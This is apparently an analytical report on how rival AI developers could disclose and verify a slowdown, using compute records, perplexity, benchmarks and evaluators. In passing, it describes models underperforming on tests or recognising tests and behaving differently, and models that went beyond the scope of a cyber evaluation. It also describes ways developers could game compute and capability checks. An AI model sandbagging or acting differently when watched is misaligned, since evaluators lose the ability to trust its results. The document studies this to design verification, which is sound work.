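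Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology could reduce enmity by building trust. In their model, the leader's safety level is the gap between developers divided by enmity (d / e), so a transfer that halves the gap must also halve enmity just to leave the risk unchanged. Sharing is easier to justify when the leader chooses what to share. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which a laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If being first is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. The leader shares knowledge in this pact to secure the laggard's restraint, rather than to prove that a developer has slowed.

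### When developers can make agreements

In the two main models, the race is a single contest. Each competitor chooses a safety level once, and none can promise to be careful on condition that its rival is careful too. Mutual disclosure is meant to make such promises possible, so the models leave out its main benefit.

A close race with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 shows how large this omission is. Without an agreement, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.4 and its rival 0.2. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5, so both would gain from an agreement to be careful. But the weaker team could secretly cut its precautions by slightly more than 0.2, win the race, and get almost 0.8. The agreement would therefore still depend on catching a breach in time.

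Armstrong and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They mention agreements that would let teams escape the race to the bottom, and warn that secrecy can obstruct the trust such agreements require. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that information may play a different role when competitors can make agreements and respond to each other's behaviour.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could let rivals see a firm's internal progress sooner. Their result is better evidence for disclosing the rate of progress than the level of capability, because the two firms in the model start out equally capable and both know it. A firm can therefore learn from a capability report only whether its rival has sped up, and not that the race is unexpectedly close, which is the danger in *Racing to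 the Precipice*.

With enmity at 1, a team that knows it will lose gets nothing whether or not the winner is careful, so it has no reason to agree to anything. Before the team knows who is ahead, it still has a chance of winning and can gain from an agreement that makes the winner's AI safe. Developers would therefore do better to settle the limits before they exchange capability figures.

### What to leave out

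A disclosure scheme should not give rivals capability scores for unreleased models, rankings of the participants, or estimates of the gaps between them. The drawback is that a developer with a large lead might have slowed down on its own if it had known about the lead. Announcing the gap only when it is wide would still reveal close races, because participants could infer one whenever there was no announcement.

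A developer's rate of progress can also reveal how capable its models are. If its last public model scored 100 on a test and an inspector reports that its internal models have since gained five points a month, rivals will know after three months that it has reached 115. The inspector should tell rivals only whether each developer has stayed within the agreed limit. If one has breached it, rivals need enough detail to decide how to respond.

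Mutual disclosure should not cover methods at all, including explanations of why a model improved. Developers that want to share safety techniques or trade other discoveries for restraint can do so under a separate agreement, in which the leading developer decides what to reveal.

The choice of limit also affects how much a simple report of compliance reveals. Confirming that every developer is below a capability threshold gives an upper bound on each one's capabilities, and if the threshold is close to the frontier, this would reveal a good deal about who could be ahead. Confirming compliance with a limit on training compute would reveal less, because two developers can get quite different capabilities from the same amount.

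## What would compute and training records show?

Training compute is only loosely tied to capability, so a limit on it reveals little about how capable a developer's models are and does little to restrain them. Compute is still the most concrete thing developers could report, because chips are expensive, use a lot of power and leave logs of the jobs they run. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, from November 2026 to January 2027, is a good test of what a rival could learn from such records.

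A rival can't even confirm from public information that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original November date and none will see the run begin in January. The post also gives one reason to believe there was some delay. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its S-1, the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

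### What six weeks of computing is worth

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times utilisation (the share of that peak the chips reach in practice), times the length of the run. For 100,000 chips that each manage 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days of 86,400 seconds, this gives:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

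These round numbers are illustrative, not Anthropic's own. On the same cluster, a six-week delay frees about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly half the compute of the whole run and enough for almost 150 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each. A rival therefore could not tell how much Anthropic had slowed without knowing how Anthropic used that compute.

Some of it may have gone to capability research. UA.News reports that Amodei, in the notes to his essay, acknowledged that smaller-scale internal research had continued and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Paying customers could have used the rest, since Anthropic says that customer demand exceeds its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If the chips went to customers, Anthropic earned money while it slowed, but if they went to testing techniques for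 the January run, it gave up much less progress than the six weeks suggest.

### Chips and electricity

The chips that a developer owns and rents limit how much it can compute. A large fall in their capacity would therefore be strong evidence of slowing, but a developer that slows has little reason to give up chips. Anthropic expected in September to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable even if the capacity went unused, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). It also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its chip count in late 2026 mostly reflects decisions it made in 2025, well before it delayed the run.

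A chip count is also easy to redefine. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which run at different speeds, so the number can fall while capacity rises. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company plans to set up its own data centres, and moving work into them would reduce the number of rented chips without slowing development. Total peak speed is a better measure, but developers would have to agree on the numerical precision, because many chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

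Electricity use shows whether chips are busy. If a data centre's consumption drops sharply for six weeks, the centre is probably not training a large model. But chips also use power when they run models for customers, so a developer that moved chips from training to serving would slow its training with little change in electricity use. A developer could also increase its compute without using more power by switching to newer chips, which do more computation per watt.

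More detailed readings might reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this would be difficult if a government were trying to disguise a training run. It could be possible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could learn what each kind of work looks like in the readings. A company would probably be less skilled at disguise than a government, though it would have the same incentive.

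### Training runs and their size

Anthropic has announced only one of these measures, the start date of a run. Rivals can use it to estimate the earliest date a new model could appear. If the next pretraining run starts in January and takes 90 days, no model built on it can appear before April. But a gap between pretraining runs doesn't stop a developer from improving and releasing models it has already pretrained. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after disclosing the delay to investors.

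Developers would also have to agree on what counts as starting a training run. A developer could call the first weeks of a run a test, or resume training an older model and describe the result as an update. A count of large runs also depends on the definition of "large", since a developer can stay below any threshold by doing several smaller runs instead.

FLOP per run avoids some of this, because a fall in the size of the biggest run would show that a developer had stopped scaling up. However, the measure would not capture a large run that the developer had split up. Scher and Thiergart write that distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model, could let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each do the work of a large one. On the assumptions above, each site would contribute about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so twenty would match the full run.

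### Work that happens outside the run

When pretraining supplied most of a model's capability, a record of pretraining FLOP covered most of the training that mattered. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. They can apply it to an existing model for months, in many separate jobs, without starting another pretraining run. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of work for the chips as answering customers' queries.

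Synthetic data, which existing models generate to train later ones, causes a similar problem. Chips generate it before the training run begins, so that computation may not appear in the run's total. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, considers synthetic data one of the biggest weaknesses even of a complete pause, because a company could use the pause to stockpile data for later training. The company could also pay another firm to generate the data, or train on logs of its customers' conversations. The group would therefore have companies agree to do neither.

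Models also do much of the research. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The compute they use isn't part of any training run, but it helps determine how good the next model will be. A fair total for a model would include its pretraining, any earlier model it was built from, its reinforcement learning and the data generated for it. There is no obvious way to divide the agents' work among models, because one discovery may improve every later model.

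### How developers divide their compute

The division of compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers comes closest to what a rival wants to know. The think tank IFP bases its definition of pacing on this division. Under that definition, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff towards serving users or making further automation safer once automated AI research passed a risk threshold.

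Anthropic's S-1 gives a baseline from before the delay, though some of these figures are estimates by Tom's Hardware:

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

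Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year. If a later filing showed its share falling, this would suggest that Anthropic was giving priority to something else, though the amount could still be growing. For example, if Anthropic's total compute doubled and the share for this work dropped from 66% to 40%, the work would still use about a fifth more compute than before.

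The shares also depend on how the categories are defined. For instance, counting free access as serving customers raises that category's share from 27% to 34%. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split, so an outsider can't trace the compute that the delay freed.

Safety research is harder still to measure. About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). When work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. This makes the figure conservative, but Anthropic could raise it just by changing the rule.

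News reports disagree about another figure in the same release. The Business Times describes 12% as the share of AI-conducted research that went to safety, while EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven work. Developers who exchanged such numbers would also need to exchange the definitions. They would need to share new numbers regularly, because figures from one week in July can't show a trend. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on pacing, and that embedded evaluators will monitor those figures.

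Anthropic's work during the delay shows that safety work is hard to separate from capability work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments (the settings in which models practise tasks) to strengthen alignment. These changes could easily make the January model more capable too.

AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two aims, so it proposes to make companies publish their safety work instead of asking a regulator to classify it. If a company used this compute for capability research, it would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing their safety methods on the company's best models and code for fear of revealing them, which would make the results less useful.

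### Records that would confirm a slowdown

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a violation. The cluster in the example above provides about 100 million chip-hours in six weeks. If the register left 2% of them unexplained, the operator could hide about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is far too little for a frontier pretraining run but enough for some useful experiments.

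To confirm that Anthropic really slowed, an evaluator would need to see:

- the original training plan and the chip reservations for November, dated before the decision to delay
- job logs from every cluster that Anthropic owns or rents, matched against its cloud providers' bills
- a list of the models it saved during the delay and the earlier model from which each one came
- the amount of synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts that it generated and kept for January
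- the compute its AI agents used for research
- staff assignments, since Amodei says that dozens of people have left the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams for safety work
- the same records for several months before the delay

Without the earlier records, the evaluator could tell what Anthropic did in December but not whether it was less than usual. If capability research used no more compute than before and the freed chips served customers or safety work, the delay was a real slowdown. If capability research took up most of the 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic postponed one model but kept much of its pace. Whether an outsider could trust the logs is a separate problem.

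### Why the same compute goes further each month

Even if an evaluator accounted for every chip, the January run would get more from the same compute than the November one, because researchers keep finding better methods. If algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of compute yields, triples each year, it grows by a factor of 3^(42/365), or about 1.13, in six weeks (42 days). The same chips running for the same 90 days would therefore produce what 13% more compute would have produced in November.

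Anthropic could also use this gain to reach the capability planned for the November run in about 79 days instead of 90, which would cut the delay from 42 days to about 31.

The rate of improvement is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. This is a yearly efficiency gain of 2.8 times, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

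| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain in six weeks | Days saved on a 90-day run | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 7% | 6 | 36 days |
| 3 times | 13% | 11 | 31 days |
| 5.3 times | 21% | 16 | 26 days |
| 9 times | 29% | 20 | 22 days |

The last row is a guess at what could happen if AI has sped up the research. METR found Anthropic's models improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If efficiency gains had also doubled in pace, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, but METR did not measure efficiency directly. The table also assumes that research continued at full speed during the delay, although moving staff to safety work should have slowed it somewhat.

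Efficiency gains loosen any fixed limit on compute. If efficiency triples each year, a developer that may use 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP on a run this year could get the same result from about 10^26 next year. The limit would have to fall by two-thirds annually to hold capability constant. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for a cap on each run and suggest that experts lower it whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less compute, so the cap would fall only after such a model had been trained.

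### A cap on each run or on the total

A cap on each run is simple to state, and a developer can calculate in advance whether a planned run would comply. But it doesn't limit the number of runs. The cluster in the example provides about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so under a cap of 10^26 FLOP it could carry out twelve full-sized runs, each of which might build on the last. The cap would also allow unlimited small experiments, which are the source of many efficiency gains.

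A cap on total capability compute covers all of this work, including reinforcement learning, synthetic data and research by AI agents. AI Futures Project achieves the same effect by setting minimum shares for other uses. In its main example, companies must use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability work. The group assumes that the safety research would still advance capabilities about as much as using another 5% of compute for capability work. To comply, Anthropic would have to more than double the share of its compute that serves outside customers.

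The drawback of this broader coverage is that someone must decide what counts as capability research, and an evaluator must track every chip instead of looking for a few large jobs. A limit set as a share of total compute also rises with that total. If total compute doubles each year, the amount allowed under a 5% limit doubles too, so developers would do better to fix the limit in FLOP and lower it as efficiency improves.

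AI Futures Project also acknowledges that holding research compute to a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group thinks that time would be more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research.

Amodei would rather have the law set capability thresholds than limit compute. A capability threshold doesn't loosen as efficiency improves, and developers who find a safer or cheaper method may use it. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue for limiting compute instead, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for, while a regulator can limit compute before the model exists.

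Compliance with a threshold also doesn't show developers whether a rival is slowing, because a company well below the threshold could race towards it at full speed without breaking any rule. A compute limit binds from the first day, even if it gradually loosens. AI Futures Project would therefore combine limits on how companies divide their compute with regular capability measurements to show when those limits need tightening.

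## What would capability results show?

In September, Amodei said the aim of pacing is to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Some of that improvement, possibly a large part, comes from better methods, which compute records don't capture. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. An evaluator therefore needs to test what the models can do as well as count the chips.

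The models on sale are the wrong ones to test for a developer's current progress, because the developer chooses when to release them. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. A rival that judged Anthropic by its products that spring could have been up to four months out of date. A developer can also appear to be advancing after it has stopped training, by releasing models it finished earlier.

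For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The unreleased models' scores rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have drawn that conclusion.

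### OpenAI's perplexity scores

In late November OpenAI published a measure of its models, including one still in internal use. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that all developers adopt the measure.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the model's loss on it is −ln p, which is small for a confident correct prediction and large for a surprise. L is the average loss per token over a test text, in units called nats, and perplexity is its exponential:

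perplexity = e^L

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one-half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. OpenAI reports L, which it calls log-perplexity. The middle column below converts its figures, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
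|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative capabilities, as yet unknown |

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor their models better. OpenAI has not proposed where to set the first limit, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

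Pachocki calls the figures sensitive because they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". They show rivals how quickly OpenAI's pretraining is improving, months before customers see the result. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, infers from the publication that such figures can't be very sensitive and that Anthropic should release its own. This doesn't quite follow, because OpenAI may have given up something valuable, or it may not have minded rivals and customers learning that its models were improving fast. Anthropic may also have a legal reason to wait, since the quiet period after its share sale lasts until 14 December.

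Pachocki acknowledges four problems with perplexity. It doesn't correspond to any task people care about, developers' scores are hard to compare, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest score a perfect model could reach.

A measure of slowing that leaves out later training has a serious flaw. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A rival that tracked only perplexity would have thought OpenAI had almost stopped making progress.

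Some text is unpredictable however good the model is, so loss has a minimum above zero. Because that minimum is unknown, the rate of progress is hard to judge. A model that improves from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 has removed 38% of its avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.60, but only 17% if it is 0.40. As models approach the minimum, their scores will change more slowly and each small gain will remove a larger share of the avoidable loss that remains, so a developer could seem to be slowing when it wasn't.

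### Comparing two developers' scores

Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and this alone can reverse a comparison. Suppose two developers test their models on the same text:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Average token length | 4 bytes | 5 bytes |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

A has the lower perplexity, but B's model is the better predictor. B's tokens are longer, so it has fewer of them to predict. On a million bytes of text, A makes 250,000 predictions with a total loss of 500,000 nats, while B makes 200,000 with a total loss of 480,000. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

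bits per byte = L / (bytes per token × ln 2)

The choice of unit would matter a great deal in an agreement. If developers agreed not to go below a perplexity of 9, only A would be in breach, even though B has the better model. A could then comply by switching to longer tokens, without making its model worse.

Microsoft has already compared one of its models directly with one of OpenAI's. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible because Microsoft splits text the same way as OpenAI and had its permission to use the test. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that developers may need to use bits per byte and different test texts in future.

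The choice of test text affects the score whatever unit is used. A model trained on a lot of similar code will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on prose. Using several test texts from different fields would reduce this advantage, if developers could not train on them. An evaluator could instead compare each developer's new models only with its own earlier ones, which is enough to tell whether that developer has slowed. This would also keep rivals from learning how close they are, which they could learn from Microsoft's score.

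### Benchmarks, indices and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. Once models solve nearly all the tasks, scores stop rising even if the models keep improving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to stay difficult for years now reach this point in months. One example is CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, according to Anthropic.

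METR's time horizon puts models of very different ability on one scale. It is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length means how long the task takes skilled people. METR hired programmers and timed them on the tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds, and GPT-5's was about three hours.

The longest tasks in a test limit the time horizon it can measure. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours and said this was near the most it could measure without new tasks. Adding longer tasks would be expensive. Timing three people on each of 100 tasks that take a month, or 160 hours, would require 48,000 hours of skilled work, and models might have improved by the time it was finished.

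Composite indices combine many benchmarks, so they can keep rising as individual tests saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, also reflected progress from reasoning models that perplexity did not. The group's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as it had before. Reasoning models appeared at roughly that time.

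The index is too imprecise to show a short delay. Anthropic estimates that its models gained 15.5 points a year before the latest acceleration and 28.8 afterwards, so six weeks of progress amounts to between 1.8 and 3.3 points. Epoch's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro is about seven points wide, from 151.5 to 158.4. Scores for one developer's successive models on the same tests may be more precise, but the estimated rate of progress also depends on the starting point chosen for the trend. When Anthropic dated the acceleration from Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5, its estimate of the speed-up rose from 1.9 times to 4.3 times.

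Every benchmark score depends on how the test was run. Suppose a model solves a task on 30% of attempts. If the tester allows five independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works, the model succeeds 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). More computing time or better software tools can also raise the score. A developer could therefore hide progress, or appear to make it, by changing the set-up.

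Companies usually want high scores to help sell their models, but an agreement to slow would also give them a reason to want low ones. A company could submit an earlier version of the model, make little effort to draw out its abilities, or train it to fail certain tasks. The model could also underperform without anyone at the company intending it. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, which would let them behave differently during a test. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a model can't do something, although a high score shows that it can. An evaluator could compare the score with that of the product the company later sells, but the company might not release that product until months after the breach.

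People can disagree about what even good results mean. Anthropic sets an early-warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen the private version of Anthropic's report and much other internal data, so lack of access is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. An agreement that relied on such a threshold would need someone to settle these disputes.

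### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses an Epoch AI scale described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works without human involvement.

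Anthropic had its own models rate internal work records, including Slack messages, on this scale. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Work records are probably a better source than staff opinion. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that the answers provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and how the company framed the questions. But Claude's ratings of its own work could be too high or too low, and a newer version might rate the same records differently. Outsiders could check for this by rating a random sample of the records. With 400 records, the sampling error on a share of 26% would be about four percentage points either way, small enough to confirm a rise as large as the one Anthropic reported.

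The share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). METR's estimate of the actual acceleration is higher, perhaps because AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also objects to such measures because AI changes what work a company does. If agents run thousands of minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, AI's share of the work rises but progress may barely change.

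The index could also rise during a real slowdown. If Anthropic moved researchers to safety and let Claude do more of the remaining capability work, AI would lead a larger share of that work even though the total had shrunk. The index is more useful as a warning that research may soon need few people, at which point a developer could speed up without hiring.

Anthropic suggests that other developers regularly publish comparable figures, though Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method. Developers would have to agree on how to divide work into tasks. If one counts a week's project as a single task and another counts each of its 50 steps, their shares will differ even if they use AI in the same way. The Israeli newspaper Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* reports that Anthropic sees the index as a complement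 to capability tests, because the index covers how developers build models while the tests cover only the result.

### The waiting period before a model helps build its successor

A waiting period directly limits AI's role in research. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law Amodei proposes would have a similar exemption, and that a qualified agency could extend the initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

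The wait gives people time to examine a model before it influences the next one. It delays research by much less than its own length, because the company can keep using the previous model. Suppose research goes twice as fast with the old model as with people alone, and would go three times as fast with the new one. During a 14-day wait, the company does 28 days' worth of unaided work instead of 42, and with the new model it would make up the difference in less than five days. On the same assumptions, a 60-day wait would delay research by 20 days, and a 90-day wait by 30.

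To check compliance, an evaluator would need four kinds of record:

- the date of every saved version of the model, with test results, to show when it became capable enough for the wait to apply
- usage logs showing which staff, agents and automated systems ran the model, and for what
- the origin of training data, code and experimental designs, to show whether the model contributed to its successor
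- a list of exempt safety projects and where their results went

The dates matter because a developer could use a nearly finished model before it declares training complete. It could also divide one large advance into several small ones, so that no model counts as significantly more capable than the last. Ten successive improvements of 5% compound to 63%.

Anthropic has a starting point for the usage logs. It says every action its research agents take on its systems first passes through an automated monitor, and it analysed more than a billion of their decisions in August. If the monitor also recorded which model made each decision, an evaluator could search the records for uses of the new model during the wait. The exemption is harder to police because safety and capability work overlap and, as Tech Trenches objects, Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

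### Measures that would be hard to satisfy together

A developer can get round any one of these measures, but it would have difficulty getting round the following four at once without slowing:

1. **Prediction.** An evaluator measures the bits per byte of the developer's best base model on several private texts.
2. **Performance.** The best fully trained model attempts new, long tasks with a fixed allowance of time, attempts and compute.
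3. **Efficiency.** The developer trains a small model to a fixed standard using its current methods, and the evaluator records how much compute this takes.
4. **Effort.** Compute accounting covers all capability work, including research by AI agents, and a log shows which models took part.

The evaluator would take the measurements every month or two, include unreleased models, and compare each developer with its own earlier rate.

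A developer that stopped pretraining but put the effort into reinforcement learning would appear to have slowed if judged by prediction, but not if judged by performance. If it postponed its next large model and spent the time finding better methods, as Anthropic could have done during its six-week delay, the efficiency test could reveal the progress. If training the small model took 10^22 FLOP in January and half as much in July, the developer's methods would have become twice as efficient in six months, even if it had not trained a single large model. The developer could cheat by using old methods for the test, so the evaluator would have to compare the test code with the code used in its real experiments. A developer that made its models underperform would still have to hide the compute it had used to improve them.

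An honest developer could also fail, because a lucky discovery can improve efficiency sharply with little effort. The effort measure would help an evaluator tell this apart from a breach, although rivals might reasonably care more about the new capability than about how the developer got it. None of the four would detect an idea that a researcher had saved for later, but researchers usually need experiments to test an idea, and those use compute.

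## Who would receive the information, and what do they receive now?

The evidence that would confirm a slowdown includes test scores for unreleased models, training code and a log of what every chip did. The recipient has to see enough of this evidence to judge whether the developer stayed within the agreed limit, but tell rivals only the conclusion.

| Recipient | What it could see | Whom it answers to | What it could tell rivals |
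|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor | Whatever the developers agree to swap | Its own shareholders | It is the rival, so it keeps all it learns |
| An industry body | What members submit | The members | What the members allow |
| An independent evaluator | Internal models, records and staff, within a contract | Its own board, though the developer controls access | What the contracts permit |
| A government agency | What the law entitles it to demand | Ministers, legislators and courts | What confidentiality rules permit |
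| The public | What developers choose or have to publish | Nobody | Everything |

A direct exchange between competitors is quick and needs no new institution. But a developer can't take back what it has told a rival, and the rival would have to judge the evidence for itself, which requires the details the developer wants to protect. An industry body could collect the figures and report only the result. But its members pay for it and decide what it may investigate, so it is badly placed to accuse one of them of cheating.

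A government agency can compel companies to answer. It may also see several developers at once. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and "another lab" had gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber evaluation. OpenAI's account does not name the other developer.

Publishing information also gives it to rivals that disclose nothing. Some developers already publish voluntary answers to the Hiroshima reporting framework, a common set of questions. OpenAI's answers, in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, cover matters such as which outside groups test its models. Readers can learn little from these about how fast OpenAI is moving.

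### An early design: coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how news from one developer could make the others stop. Their scheme starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. They resume once they have put adequate safeguards in place. The scheme has four versions:

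- **Voluntary pausing:** developers publish their test results, and public pressure is the only thing that makes anyone pause.
- **Pausing agreement:** developers sign a contract to have their models tested, notify one another of failures and pause. They monitor each other, and those that break the contract pay a penalty.
- **Mutual auditor:** one auditor tests every participant's models, passes on the news of a failure and decides when work may resume.
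- **Pausing requirements:** the law obliges developers to commission tests and pause after a failure. A regulator alerts the others and can impose fines.

Suppose developers A, B and C have all signed contracts with the same auditor. The mutual-auditor version would then work as follows:

1. The auditor tests all the frontier models that the three develop, using the same tests and thresholds for each.
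2. One of A's models fails, and the auditor informs A.
3. A stops training that model and similar ones, withholds them from customers and holds back related research.
4. The auditor notifies B and C, as A's contract permits.
5. B and C pause work on similar models and restrict access to any already in use.
6. A contains the model, and the auditor investigates why it failed.
7. All three resume only when the auditor gives permission, possibly after harder tests than the one that triggered the pause.

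Alaga and Schuett favour this version because it is more reliable than voluntary pausing and easier to achieve than a law. It combines disclosure, some verification and a commitment to act. The auditor has access to the models, so it can check, at least in part, that B and C have paused.

But danger triggers the notice, so until a model fails, B and C learn nothing about whether A is speeding up or slowing down. When one does fail, the notice reveals that A has reached a capability that B and C may lack, and they could race harder if they do not trust the pause. The paper also does not settle what counts as a failure or how similar two models must be for both to stop. Alaga and Schuett add that if developers could choose different auditors, a developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Lawfare explains that the legal risk depends on which version developers adopt.

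In 2023 Alaga and Schuett found only one organisation able to act as a mutual auditor, ARC Evals. It has since become METR and has agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed would check a company's safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that the evaluators would observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them, and speak directly to employees.

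Testing models just before release can miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests on a final version could not have caught it. Mutual disclosure also requires early access.

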